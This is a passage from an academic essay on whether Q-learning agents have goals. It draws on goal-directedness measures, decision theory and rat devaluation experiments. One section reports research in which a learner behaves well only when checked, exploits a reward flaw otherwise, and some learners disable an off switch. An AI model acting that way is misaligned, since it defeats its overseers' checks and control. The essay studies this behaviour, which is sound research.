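Observers can make progress by restricting the goals they consider. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares how likely a policy is to result from optimising a randomly chosen reward with how likely it is to be picked at random. Suppose an observer of the counter game allows rewards only for wins and losses, and picks both at random. Half the time the reward for a win is higher, which produces the counter player's policy. A random choice among the eight tables produces it only one time in eight, so the ratio is four. "Always take one" has a ratio of zero, because no unequal pair of rewards for winning and losing makes it optimal. But the observer assumed in advance that the program's goals could concern results and not moves, and did not infer this from its behaviour.

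Testing an agent in new games can give further evidence of its goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that an experimenter who designs the games can in principle identify the goal if the agent sees everything relevant, acts optimally and carries its goal perfectly into each new game. The frozen counter player does not meet the last condition once the rules change.

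### Objections to measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Part of their argument is that the same behaviour could fit both a broad goal and a more specific one. A tennis player, for example, might want to win a match, or to win it by a certain margin. Similarly, the counter player might want to win, or to win within two moves. Every win from four counters fits both descriptions, so games from four counters can't show which is right.

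They also use a maze with no cheese to criticise MacDermott's measure. A mouse that wants cheese can do no better there than one that wanders at random, so the measure fails to separate having a goal from being able to reach it. This criticism is weaker if the score measures evidence of a goal, as MacDermott and colleagues intend. With a pile of three counters and a perfect opponent, the counter player loses whatever it does, so its move is no evidence of whether it wanted to win, and a score of 0 is correct.

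Their example of two mice competing for the same cheese is harder to answer. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects of it, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. The counter game avoids this problem because its opponent moves at random, but the problem would return if two Q-learners trained against each other. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement shows how well a system fits the observer's model, not a property of the system itself.

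In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend this conclusion from goals to agency in general. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. An observer has to make a choice before applying any of these conditions. The counter player is a frozen policy if the observer draws the boundary around its table alone, and a learner if the boundary also includes the update rule. The frozen policy plays differently from different piles but never changes what it does from the same pile, so whether it adapts depends on what the observer counts as adapting. An observer could also say that a thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues call a set of such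 choices a reference frame.

Abel and colleagues describe these choices as arbitrary, which seems too strong. A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but it has a definite value once people agree to measure it from the platform. Likewise, once an observer has specified whether they mean the learner or the frozen policy, and which changes to the game they are considering, whether the agent's play will adapt is a matter of fact. They themselves suggest that Dennett's criterion, usefulness for prediction, might help to choose between frames. Frame-dependence explains how MacDermott's score and Kenton's definition can rank the learner and the frozen policy in opposite orders without either being wrong.

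### Useful and true

Realists about goals object that a description can be useful without being true. Sailors can navigate by assuming that the stars circle the Earth. Similarly, "it wants to win" could predict the counter player's moves even if nothing in the program amounts to wanting. Rajcic and Søgaard connect this objection with a philosophical tradition in which a reason for acting is an inner state that causes the action. On that view, an observer who attributes a goal is making a claim about the program's internal states, which may be false even if the predictions are accurate.

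A realist can test such claims by looking inside the agent. Arghal and colleagues did this with a language model that had to find its way across a grid. From the model's internal activity, they decoded a rough map of its own position and the target's, as well as some of the moves it was planning. Its behaviour alone was harder to interpret. In one version of the task, it picked up a useless key in 17% of attempts, which might reflect a goal or just a distraction. The counter player is easy to inspect, since it contains only seven numbers attached to piles and moves. The only disagreement is about whether those numbers are enough for it to have a goal.

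Dennett replies that the intentional stance picks out real patterns. He imagines Martians who can predict everything a stockbroker does from physics alone, down to the finger movements used to order some shares. But they miss the fact that many other movements would have placed the same order, which is as objective as any fact in physics. Dennett also doesn't think that each belief or goal needs its own part inside the system. He recalls a programmer complaining that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was accurate and useful, although no line of the program contained such a rule.

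On this reply, the case for attributing a goal is stronger the further the pattern extends. In the frozen counter player, it doesn't extend far. A program that wanted to win would take two from a pile of five, to leave the opponent with three, but the table has no entry for five. For piles of up to four counters, saying "it wants to win" saves an observer little effort compared with listing the three moves. AlphaGo's network plays well in positions it has never encountered, and nobody could list all its moves. By Dennett's standard, the case for saying that it wants to win is therefore much stronger for the network than for the table, regardless of which algorithm trained each.

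## Where Q-learning and reward maximisation part

The obvious alternative to saying that a Q-learner aims to maximise return is that it aims to solve the Bellman optimality equation. By the convergence theorem, the learner's table comes to satisfy this equation. Acting on those values then brings the highest return, but only if the program carries out the actions it selects and the world doesn't react to its policy. If either assumption fails, the learner can satisfy the equation and still get less reward than it could.

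### Walking along a cliff

A common teaching example shows a mild form of this. A program has to cross a grid of four rows and twelve columns, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. Stepping onto a cliff square has a reward of −100 and sends the program back to the start. Every other move has a reward of −1. The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves.

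Q-learning learns the route along the edge, which is the best route for a program that never makes a random move. But this program makes a tenth of its moves at random, in any of four directions. On each of the ten squares above the cliff it has a 2.5% chance of stepping off, so about 22% of crossings end in a fall. A related algorithm, Sarsa, learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. While both are still exploring, Sarsa averages roughly −25 per game and Q-learning roughly −50.

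The two algorithms differ in one term of the update target:

Q-learning: r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the program actually takes next

Sarsa is named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. On a square next to the cliff, Q-learning's target always uses the table entry for the best next move, which is to keep walking. Sarsa's target uses the entry for the move the program is about to make. Sometimes that move is a step off the cliff, which lowers Sarsa's values for every square along the edge.

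In the counter game, the difference is too small to change which opening the algorithms choose. Q-learning gives "take one from 4" a value of 1. A Sarsa learner that makes a tenth of its moves at random gives it 0.975, because half the time it will face two counters, and then it has a 5% chance of blundering. The program's real chance of winning while it explores is 0.975, so Q-learning's estimate is slightly too high.

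The textbook view has a good explanation for the cliff result. If we freeze both policies and turn off the random moves, Q-learning's route earns a higher return than Sarsa's. If the random moves gradually become rarer during training, both algorithms learn the route along the edge. So Q-learning does maximise a return here, namely the one its frozen policy would get without random moves. The claim that an agent is always trying to increase the reward it receives describes Sarsa more accurately, at least while exploration lasts.

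### A worn motor

That answer doesn't work if the mismatch between what the agent chooses and what it does is permanent. Suppose a delivery robot must choose between a narrow bridge and a wide corridor. The corridor always gives a reward of 8. On the bridge, going straight gives a reward of 10, and swerving makes the robot fall and gives a reward of 0. The robot's motor is worn, so three times in ten it swerves when ordered to go straight. With no discounting, the bridge is therefore worth 7 on average, and a robot that maximised its reward would take the corridor.

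A Q-learner that records what its wheels did will take the bridge. Going straight always earns 10, so the entry for "straight" approaches 10. Swerving always earns 0, which is recorded under "swerve". The target for choosing the bridge at the junction is the higher of these two entries, so it approaches 10, which is more than 8. The robot still falls in three crossings out of ten, but each fall updates only the entry for "swerve", an action the robot didn't choose.

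Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, prove that this holds in general. They add one element to the usual description of a decision process, a rule P(a | π, s) that gives the probability that the program executes action a in state s if its policy is π. The rule can represent a worn motor, a safety constraint or a person who overrides the program. Because it depends on the whole policy, it can even represent a supervisor who inspects the program before letting it act. They then consider three objectives that a learning algorithm might have:

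- Reward maximisation: the policy has the highest expected return, given the actions that the program really executes.
- Bellman optimality: the Q-values satisfy Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)], where R is the expected immediate reward, and the policy takes the highest-valued action in each state.
- Policy value: the Q-values satisfy Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)], where a′ comes from the policy, and the policy again takes the highest-valued action.

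In an ordinary decision process, a policy that meets any one of these objectives meets the other two. If the Q-values are accurate for a policy, and no available action has a higher value than the one the policy takes, then no other policy can do better. Because the policy already takes the highest-valued action in each state, the second and third equations have the same solution.

Q-learning and reward maximisation diverge once the executed action can differ from the chosen one. Reward maximisation accounts for the wear because it counts only the reward the robot receives. The Bellman optimality equation has no term for the rule P, so its solution is the same as if the motor were new. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning with a table converges to that solution, provided it keeps trying every action in every state. That condition matters more than usual here because a constraint might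 stop the program from ever executing some actions.

The third objective has two versions. If a′ is the action the policy selects, the learner, called virtual Sarsa, does not account for the wear, and neither does Q-learning. If a′ is the action the program executes, the learner, called empirical Sarsa, accounts for alterations to later actions but not to the action it is choosing now. In the robot's case, empirical Sarsa values the bridge at 7 and takes the corridor. In some environments, though, its equations have no solution.

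Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, had already proved a special case, in which an operator sometimes interrupts a program and replaces its policy for a while. Such interruptions don't affect what Q-learning finally learns, and a small modification gives Sarsa the same property. The difference between the two algorithms comes from the equations they solve. Another natural explanation was that Q-learning learns about a policy other than the one it follows, while Sarsa learns about its own. Virtual Sarsa counts against this, because it learns about its own policy and still ignores alterations.

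### Experiments with altered actions

Langlois and Everitt tested four algorithms in a small environment. The program first chooses between a simulated task and a real one, but 10% of the time it gets the one it didn't choose. In either task it can complete the work or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the work gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw gives 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the program acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the program gets a reward of −3.

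The fourth algorithm was an evolution strategy, which tries whole policies and favours those with the highest total reward. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The last column of the table follows from the payoffs.

| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
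| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa earned far less reward than the other two because they kept choosing reality and trying to exploit the flaw, and the supervisor kept stopping them. A program that chose reality and always completed the work would have averaged 1.8. The evolution strategy found the highest-reward policy, which behaves well in simulation to pass the check.

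The algorithms also ran in two grid worlds from earlier work. In one, drinking a bottle of whisky brings a small reward but makes many of the program's later moves random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided it. In the other, a supervisor may stop the program from moving unless it first disables an off switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, and the other two disabled it. Each algorithm treated changes to its moves as its equation predicts, though whether ignoring those changes looks sensible or foolish depends on the environment.

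The result depends on what the learner records. If the robot's log contained its orders instead of its wheel movements, the entry for "straight" would average seven successes and three falls and approach 7, and the robot would take the corridor. Ordinary Q-learning would then account for the wear as part of the environment. Langlois and Everitt point this out, but add that logging orders works only when the alteration depends on what the policy orders in the current state. The supervisor's check depends on what the policy would do in another state, so changing the log wouldn't help.

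One could describe the robot on the bridge as maximising reward under the false belief that its motor is sound. This one simple belief covers every degree of wear, so it isn't one of the contrived beliefs that can make any behaviour look optimal. But it is an odd belief, because the robot's experience contradicts it three times in ten, and the learner has nowhere to store it and no way to revise it. The assumption that the program will execute the best next action is built into the "max" in the update target.

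### Worlds that respond to the policy

Like the supervisor, other parts of the world can react to what a policy would do. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. If a car drove cautiously on days chosen at random, other drivers wouldn't know which kind of day it was, and caution would prove safer but slightly slower. But once drivers learn that cars of this type are always cautious, they cut in front of these cars. So the result of driving cautiously on a given day also depends on how often the car does so.

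They study decision processes in which the rewards and the next state may depend on the policy directly. The name "Newcomblike" comes from a puzzle in philosophy about someone who can predict your choice. In their version there are two boxes, and the predictor fills one of them according to the program's policy. The program can take that box alone or both. If p is the probability that the policy takes one box, then one box contains 10 with probability p and nothing otherwise, and taking both always brings 5 more. So

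value of taking one box = 10p

value of taking both = 5 + 10p

average reward of the policy = p × 10p + (1 − p) × (5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p

Under any given policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. But the average reward rises with p, the probability of taking one box, so the best policy is to always take one box. That policy earns 10, while always taking both earns 5.

Suppose a Q-learner that makes a tenth of its moves at random starts out preferring one box. It takes one box 95% of the time, for an average reward of 9.5. When it takes both, it averages 14.5, so the entry for "both" soon becomes the higher one and the program switches. It now takes one box only 5% of the time (p = 0.05). The average reward is now 5.5 for both boxes and 0.5 for one, so it doesn't switch back. Learning has reduced its average reward from 9.75 to 5.25, even though its comparison of the two actions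 was accurate at each stage.

The policy the program ends up with is ratifiable, a term that Bell and colleagues borrow from decision theory. A policy is ratifiable if, while the program follows it, every action the program sometimes takes has the highest value available. Taking both boxes has the higher value whether the program always takes both or always takes one, so always taking both is ratifiable and always taking one is not.

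"Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" proves that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable. The proof assumes that the learner eventually chooses the highest-valued action almost always, and that its Q-values become accurate for the policy it settles on. Tabular Q-learning and Sarsa meet the second condition if they keep exploring, use suitable step sizes and face rewards that vary smoothly with the policy. If some other action were better under the final policy, exploration would reveal it, and the learner would move away from that policy.

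A learner that stops exploring has to meet only a weaker condition, that all the actions it still takes are equally good. Any policy without randomness meets this condition, including always taking one box. So a program that stopped exploring early enough could keep getting the reward of 10, because it would never learn that taking both boxes would bring 15.

Some Q-learners never settle on a policy. In another example from Bell and colleagues, the program chooses between Aleppo and Damascus, Death goes to the city he predicts it will visit, and the program gets 10 if it avoids him. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy, with an average reward of 5. A learner that always favours the city with the higher Q-value can't choose evenly. While it favours Damascus, Death is usually there, so Aleppo's Q-value ends up higher and the learner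 switches. The same thing then happens in reverse. A learner whose action probabilities vary smoothly with its Q-values can settle in some games of this kind, but Bell and colleagues prove that in one three-action game it almost certainly never does.

Q-learning departs from reward maximisation differently in the two-box game than in the worn motor case. With the worn motor, one fixed equation had a solution and Q-learning found it. In the game, the best policy doesn't satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, because the equation compares actions as if the rest of the world stayed the same. The learner reaches a kind of self-consistency, in which its estimates match its experience and its actions are the best according to those estimates. In an ordinary decision process, with enough exploration, reaching this self-consistency also gets it the most reward.

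Bell and colleagues expect most real situations to depend only partly on the policy. In the usual version of the puzzle, the predictor guesses the action itself with some fixed accuracy. An ordinary decision process can represent that, and with a good enough predictor, a Q-learner would learn to take one box because it would earn more in the games where it did so. A clearer practical example of an environment that depends on the policy is an opponent that learns from the program's habits, as happens when Q-learners play one another.

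A program can avoid the problem by comparing whole policies rather than single actions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built an agent that does this in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). It calculates each candidate policy's expected reward, assuming the worst case where it can't assign probabilities. In their version of the puzzle, the first box always holds 1, and the predictor puts 10 in the second if it expects the agent to take only that box. The agent takes only the second box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 55%, which is exactly when doing so gives a higher expected reward than taking both.

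However, Aryal and colleagues gave their agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. Their experiment confirms that comparing policies gives the answer that earns the most reward, but doesn't show that a learner could find that answer from experience. The evolution strategy that passed the supervisor's check did learn by comparing whole policies, but in doing so it ignored everything it could have inferred from individual moves.

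### An update that goes down no hill

The learners so far have kept their estimates in tables. A network such as DQN uses the same weights for many situations, so correcting one estimate changes others. People often describe training a network as gradient descent, in which each step moves the weights in the direction that most reduces some fixed quantity. For DQN, that quantity would seem to be the squared gap between the estimate and the update target.

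But the target also contains an estimate, which depends on the same weights. Writing δ for the gap, the two possible steps are proportional to

full gradient: δ × [slope of Q(s, a) − γ × slope of Q(s′, a′)]

usual update: δ × slope of Q(s, a)

where a "slope" is the rate at which an estimate changes with the weights, and a′ is the highest-valued action in s′. The usual update takes account of how the weights affect the estimate and ignores how they affect the target. Researchers therefore call it a semi-gradient. DQN's later versions compute targets with an older copy of the weights, which keeps the target still for a while, but the target moves each time the program refreshes the copy.

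The counter game shows that the usual update doesn't go downhill on any other quantity either. Let x be the entry for "take one from 4", y the entry for "take two from 2", and z the entry for the last counter. The average gap for x is 0.5y + 0.5z − x, because the opponent leaves two counters half the time and one counter the other half. The average gap for y is 1 − y. If both gaps were slopes of a single function, the effect of y on the first would have to equal the effect of x on the second, since both would be the same second derivative. But the first effect is 0.5 and the second is 0. Visiting one pile more often than another would rescale these numbers but couldn't make them equal.

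When the Q-values are stored in a table, their errors can shrink even though the updates don't follow the slope of any function. If the discount factor γ is below 1 and the learner moves every entry to its average target at once, the largest error in the table shrinks to at most γ times its previous size.

Following the full gradient wouldn't help either, because minimising the average squared prediction error can produce the wrong values. Suppose a starting state leads with equal probability to a good state, which always gives a reward of 1, or a bad state, which always gives 0. The correct values are 0.5 for the start, 1 for the good state and 0 for the bad one. With these values, the prediction error is 0.5 in size on the first step and 0 on the second, so the average squared error is 0.125. Changing the good state's value to 0.75 and the bad state's to 0.25 would make every error 0.25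 in size and reduce the average squared error to 0.0625. Q-learning makes an error smaller at each update, but its objective isn't to minimise the average squared error either.

### Values that grow without limit

Once states share weights, errors are not guaranteed to shrink. Suppose a single weight w determines two estimates, w for one state and 2w for the next, and the move between them has no reward. With w at 10 and γ at 0.99, the first state has an estimate of 10 and a target of 0.99 × 20 = 19.8. A step size of 0.1 raises w to 10.98. This also raises the second state's estimate to 21.96, so the gap between the first state's estimate and its target grows from 9.8 to about 10.8. Each further update from that move multiplies w by 1.098. If the program never updates from what follows the second state, w keeps growing.

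In 1995, Leemon Baird constructed an example in which a learner's weights grow without limit. It has seven states, eight weights and no rewards, so every correct value is 0, and setting all the weights to 0 would represent these values exactly. One action leads to the seventh state, and the other leads to one of the first six at random. The learner estimates the values for a policy that always takes the first action, using the experience of a program that takes it only one time in seven. With γ at 0.99, the weights grow without limit however small the step size, even if the learner replaces its random experience with exact averages.

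Baird's example requires shared weights, targets built from the learner's own estimates, and experience from a policy other than the one being evaluated. DQN has all three features, but its values don't necessarily diverge. Baird's example doesn't involve choosing the highest-valued action, but similar examples exist for Q-learning, which does.

Learning can also go wrong while the values stay finite. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, ran a simplified DQN three times on a problem with two states and two actions. It used a formula with two weights instead of a network, and the formula could represent the correct Q-values exactly. Every run started from the same weights, which already gave the best actions the highest values. One run returned to the best policy, another settled on a worse one, and the third switched back and forth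 between two worse policies.

They explain this by dividing the possible weights into regions, each containing the weights that favour the same actions. Within a region, the program gathers one kind of experience, and the updates move the weights towards one point. If that point lies inside the region, the weights can stay there permanently, even if the policy is poor. If the updates in each of two neighbouring regions move the weights into the other, the weights travel along the boundary while the policy switches back and forth. More training doesn't help in either case. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) describes cases in which related methods reliably settle on the worst possible policy, even though the formula could represent the best one.

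### Falling short of an objective

A defender of the textbook view can reply that all these programs have reward as their objective and merely fail to achieve it, just as a chess player can try to win and still lose.

This seems right for the learners with shared weights. Baird's runaway estimates neither satisfy the Bellman equation nor help anyone who wants reward. In Gopalan and Thoppe's experiment, the program could have found the solution to the Bellman optimality equation, but two of the three runs didn't. So these cases give no more reason to think the objective is solving the equation than to think it is maximising return. They do weaken one argument for the textbook view, that learning ends in the same place wherever it starts, because three runs from the same starting point ended in three different ways.

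The robot on the bridge is harder to explain as a failure. It has explored everything, its entries accurately record what each movement leads to, and more training would only bring them closer to the values that lead it to take the bridge. If the motor swerves more than 20% of the time, a reward maximiser would take the corridor. The robot takes the bridge, as a program that solves the Bellman optimality equation would at any rate of wear. The claim that the robot's objective is to maximise reward needs further support, because it predicts the wrong route however well the robot learns.

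Butlin defines a system's goal as the feedback that its learning rules tend to increase. Reward seems not to fit this definition in the two-box game, where Q-learning's rules cut it almost in half. He could answer that the tendency only needs to hold in normal conditions, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood. Reward would then still be the goal, but only because the rules tend to increase it in the ordinary decision processes for which Watkins designed the algorithm.

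The counter game is such a process. The program makes the moves it selects, the opponent's replies don't depend on its policy, and every move has its own entry in the table. Solving the Bellman optimality equation and maximising the chance of winning therefore lead to the same three moves.

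## Whether behaviour changes when winning stops paying

While a win earns a reward of 1, the counter player makes the same moves whether it acts because it expects to win or merely repeats moves that were rewarded before. An experimenter can separate these possibilities by removing the reward for winning and watching what the program does next. Psychologists devised a similar test for rats. Some hold that an animal is trying to reach an outcome only if it acts because it wants that outcome now and expects the action to bring it about.

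Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, ask for experimental evidence of both the belief and the desire before explaining an animal's action by its intentions. They argue that this evidence has to come from unusual conditions, because behaviour with no intention behind it also looks rational in the conditions an animal evolved for. For example, a pigeon pecks at a light because the light has always come before food. If pecking now cancels the food, the pigeon gradually stops. The light then comes before food again, so the pigeon resumes pecking and loses the food once more, often in an endless cycle.

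A Q-learner would do better than the pigeon, because its entry for pecking would fall to 0 while its entry for waiting rose. Its behaviour therefore depends on past consequences. The rat test examines whether behaviour also depends on what those consequences are worth now.

### Making the food unpleasant

In an early experiment by the psychologist Edward Tolman, rats ran through a maze nine times for bran mash and then found sunflower seeds instead. They ran more slowly the next time, as if they no longer expected the better food. But Blaisdell (2008), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, points out that the rats encountered the worse food in the maze. The seeds could have weakened a habit of running even if the rats expected nothing. A better test would be to make the food less desirable to the rat outside the maze, then observe what the rat does before its action has produced the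 devalued food.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ran two experiments of this kind, now known as outcome devaluation. Hungry rats earned one food by pressing a lever and received another food whatever they did. One group then acquired an aversion to the earned food, and a control group acquired one to the free food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reports that the aversion was created by pairing eating with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The rats then got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced any food. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls.

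The controls had an equally strong aversion to a food, so feeling ill can't explain the difference. The lever gave no food during the test, so nothing the rats learned from it then can explain the difference either. They seem to have combined two facts they learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that the pellets are now unpleasant. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla strengthened the case in 1985 with rats that pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. Blaisdell reports that after the rats developed an aversion to one of the foods, they cut back on the action that had earned it but not on the other.

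A rat may have to taste the food again, and find that it dislikes it, before its behaviour fully changes. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a row for a sugar solution. Eight received lithium chloride immediately after the session, and the other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, the first group performed the second action less, but the earlier one just as much. In a second experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again before the test, without having to work for it, also performed the earlier action less.

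### Habits in rats and people

Heavily trained rats keep pressing for food they no longer want. Psychologists call this behaviour habitual, and call behaviour goal-directed if it changes when the reward loses its value. They have found it much harder to make goal-directed behaviour habitual in people. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, knew of only one successful experiment, published by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues in 2009. Its 31 participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of them until they had had enough. Afterwards, those with three days of training pressed for that snack more than those with one day.

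De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce a similar effect, twice with Tricomi's task, and failed each time. In one attempt, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, with either two or 33 practice trials for each signal. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students they had done so. The students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal that had become useless.

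Two other teams found no effect of training length with Tricomi's task. Most of their participants didn't adjust to the devaluation, and the teams concluded that one day was enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer a simpler explanation, that many participants still wanted the snack. Someone who is full may keep earning food to eat later, or because they think a high total will look good. The researchers therefore replaced the snacks with money and made one outcome a loss. Among 107 students, training length again made no difference, but most of them adjusted. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions.

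People do form habits in some experiments. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training with a phone app made people less sensitive to devaluation. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that produces inflexible responses in about an hour, although the researchers had to exclude between 30% and 50% of participants. The failures don't undermine the logic of the test, but they show that an experimenter can conclude that a participant has no goal when the participant is pursuing a different one. Before calling an action a habit, the experimenter has to know that the outcome has lost its value to the participant.

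### Stored values and search

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) linked this research to Q-learning in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. They propose that the brain chooses actions in two ways. It can store a single number for each action in each situation, as Q-learning does, or it can store what each action leads to and work out the action's value by searching ahead. They model the first way with a version of Q-learning.

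Both methods can learn to press a lever for food. Only the search uses the fact that the lever leads to pellets, so when the rat stops wanting pellets, the search immediately gives pressing a lower value. The stored number for pressing doesn't record what pressing leads to, so it stays the same until the rat presses again and gets pellets it no longer wants.

In their model, the brain uses whichever estimate is less uncertain. Search makes better use of scarce experience, because a single new fact can change every value. But each step of a search adds some error, while looking up a stored number adds almost none. In their simulations, search controlled lever pressing early in training and stored values took over later. Search kept control of the final action, reaching into the food tray. It also kept control when there were two actions and two foods to learn about, since there was then less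 experience of each. Rats show the same pattern, and damage to different parts of their brains can remove either kind of control and leave the other.

This is good evidence for two processes, but weaker evidence that one of them is Q-learning. An exploratory analysis in the phone-app experiment linked model-free learning to goal-directed behaviour, the opposite of what Daw and colleagues would predict. This uncertainty doesn't apply to the counter player, whose method is known.

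### The counter game when a win pays nothing

Suppose the counter player has learned the correct values and is still updating them with a step size of 0.5. From now on, the reward for a win is 0. In the next game, the player takes one counter from a pile of four, the opponent takes one, and the player wins by taking the last two. The entry for "take two from 2" falls from 1 to 0.5. The entry for "take one from 4" stays at 1, because the player updated it before the win, when the best entry for a pile of two was still 1.

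If the second game goes the same way, the entry for "take one from 4" falls to 0.75. A third such game lowers it to 0.5, equal to "take two from 4", and a fourth to 0.31. In the fifth game the program opens by taking two, unless it makes a random move. With two counters left, however, it never changes its move, because each unpaid win halves the entry for taking both but leaves it above 0, the value of taking one.

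A planner given the new rewards would value every move at 0 before playing another game. It would then have no reason to prefer one move over another, so the test would be clearer if the programs had an alternative to playing. Suppose both can leave the game at four counters for a reward of 0.1, and both already assign that value to leaving. The planner leaves immediately, while the Q-learner keeps playing until its entries for both openings have fallen below 0.1.

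An even closer copy of the rat experiment would start the program from a pile of two, ten times in a row, with no reward for winning. The entry for "take two from 2" would fall to about 0.001. If the program then faced four counters, it would still take one, because the entry for "take one from 4" would still be 1. That entry would fall only after the program made the opening move again and reached a pile of two, whereas the rats in Balleine's second experiment cut back on the earlier action after only tasting the sugar. *Stimulus control of habits* describes rats that behaved more like the program. They pressed the lever as much as the controls while it gave no food, and less once it delivered the pellets they had come to dislike.

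When wins stop earning reward, the Q-learner keeps winning for a few games, then changes its opening in the fifth. A program that valued winning itself would have no reason to change, just as a keen chess player doesn't stop trying to win when a club withdraws the prize money. The Q-learner changes because wins affect its updates only through reward, as the analysis by Kenton and colleagues implies. Its early unrewarded wins come from out-of-date Q-table entries, not from valuing winning. The frozen policy would go on winning indefinitely, but only because nothing can change its moves.

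### Whether a habit can be intentional

People do many things both out of habit and on purpose, such as driving to work, and Ashton and Franklin rely on this when they attribute intentions to model-free programs. Butterfill (2022) discusses a harder case in *Lecture 02*, notes for a philosophy course. In an experiment at a cinema, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn there ate more of it than others did, even when it was stale and they disliked it. If every action has to come from an intention, either they intended to eat something they disliked or their eating wasn't an action. Butterfill considers revising this slightly, so that an action can come from either a goal-directed or a habitual process. The counter player's moves could then be actions even if it never intended to win.

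He also points out that both processes can guide the same act. Rats usually press less after devaluation but don't stop altogether, which suggests that goals and habits both influence them. The same is probably true of the driver, who has somewhere to be and will turn round if the road is closed. This shows that a habit can serve an intention in someone who has intentions, but the counter player has only habit, and the driver's case doesn't show that habit alone is enough.

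Daw and colleagues give the habitual process more credit than this, since they think both controllers are "pursuing identical rational ends". They mean that each is a reasonable way of getting reward, given limited experience and limited time to think. That is true while the world stays the same, but after devaluation only search still serves those ends, so the test can tell the two controllers apart.

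### Replay and successor representations

A Q-learner differs most from a planner when it learns only from the game it is playing. DQN also stores its experiences and trains on them again. Suppose the counter player replays its first unrewarded win three times, in order. The replays have the same effect as three more games, so "take one from 4" falls to 0.31 and the program changes its opening after a single unrewarded win. It still has to experience that win first, whereas a planner can change its play once it is told that winning no longer earns a reward. Replay can also slow the change, because if the program's memory contains hundreds of older wins with a reward of 1, replaying them will push the entries back up.

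A successor representation, which Dayan proposed in 1993, goes further towards planning. For each action, the program stores how often it expects to reach each later state, counting distant visits for less if there is discounting. It stores what each state pays separately. In a version that keeps track only of how games end, the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, o) × w(o)

where M(s, a, o) is the probability of ending o after action a, w(o) is what that ending pays, and the sum covers every ending. For a win, M is 1 for "take one from 4" and 0.5 for "take two from 4". These are the numbers already in the Q-table, because a win used to pay 1. The only change is that the program no longer stores the chance of winning and the payment as a single product. If w for a win drops to 0, every value drops to 0 at once, although the program hasn't simulated a single move. It passes the devaluation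 test without searching ahead.

The program is still less flexible than a planner, because M describes what happens under the old policy. If a win now gave a reward of −1, the program would value "take one from 4" at −1, because under the old policy it goes on to win. The correct value is −0.5, because with two counters left it could now take one and let the opponent win. M would also be wrong if the opponent were allowed to take three counters. The program would still value its usual opening as a certain win, even though an opponent choosing at random would now take all three remaining counters a third of the time.

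The devaluation test doesn't neatly separate programs that plan from programs that don't, because the result depends on whether a program represents an outcome separately from that outcome's value. An ordinary Q-table doesn't, however long it is trained.

### Pursuing an outcome slowly

Someone could reply that the Q-learner also responds to what a win is worth, though only later. Kenton and colleagues require an agent to adapt when its actions have different effects, but they don't require it to adapt within a single game. Shea, Krug and Tobler (2008) describe the habit system as similar to this, since it adjusts its action values after considerable experience of not getting reward. But they treat immediate sensitivity to devaluation as the signature of the goal-directed system.

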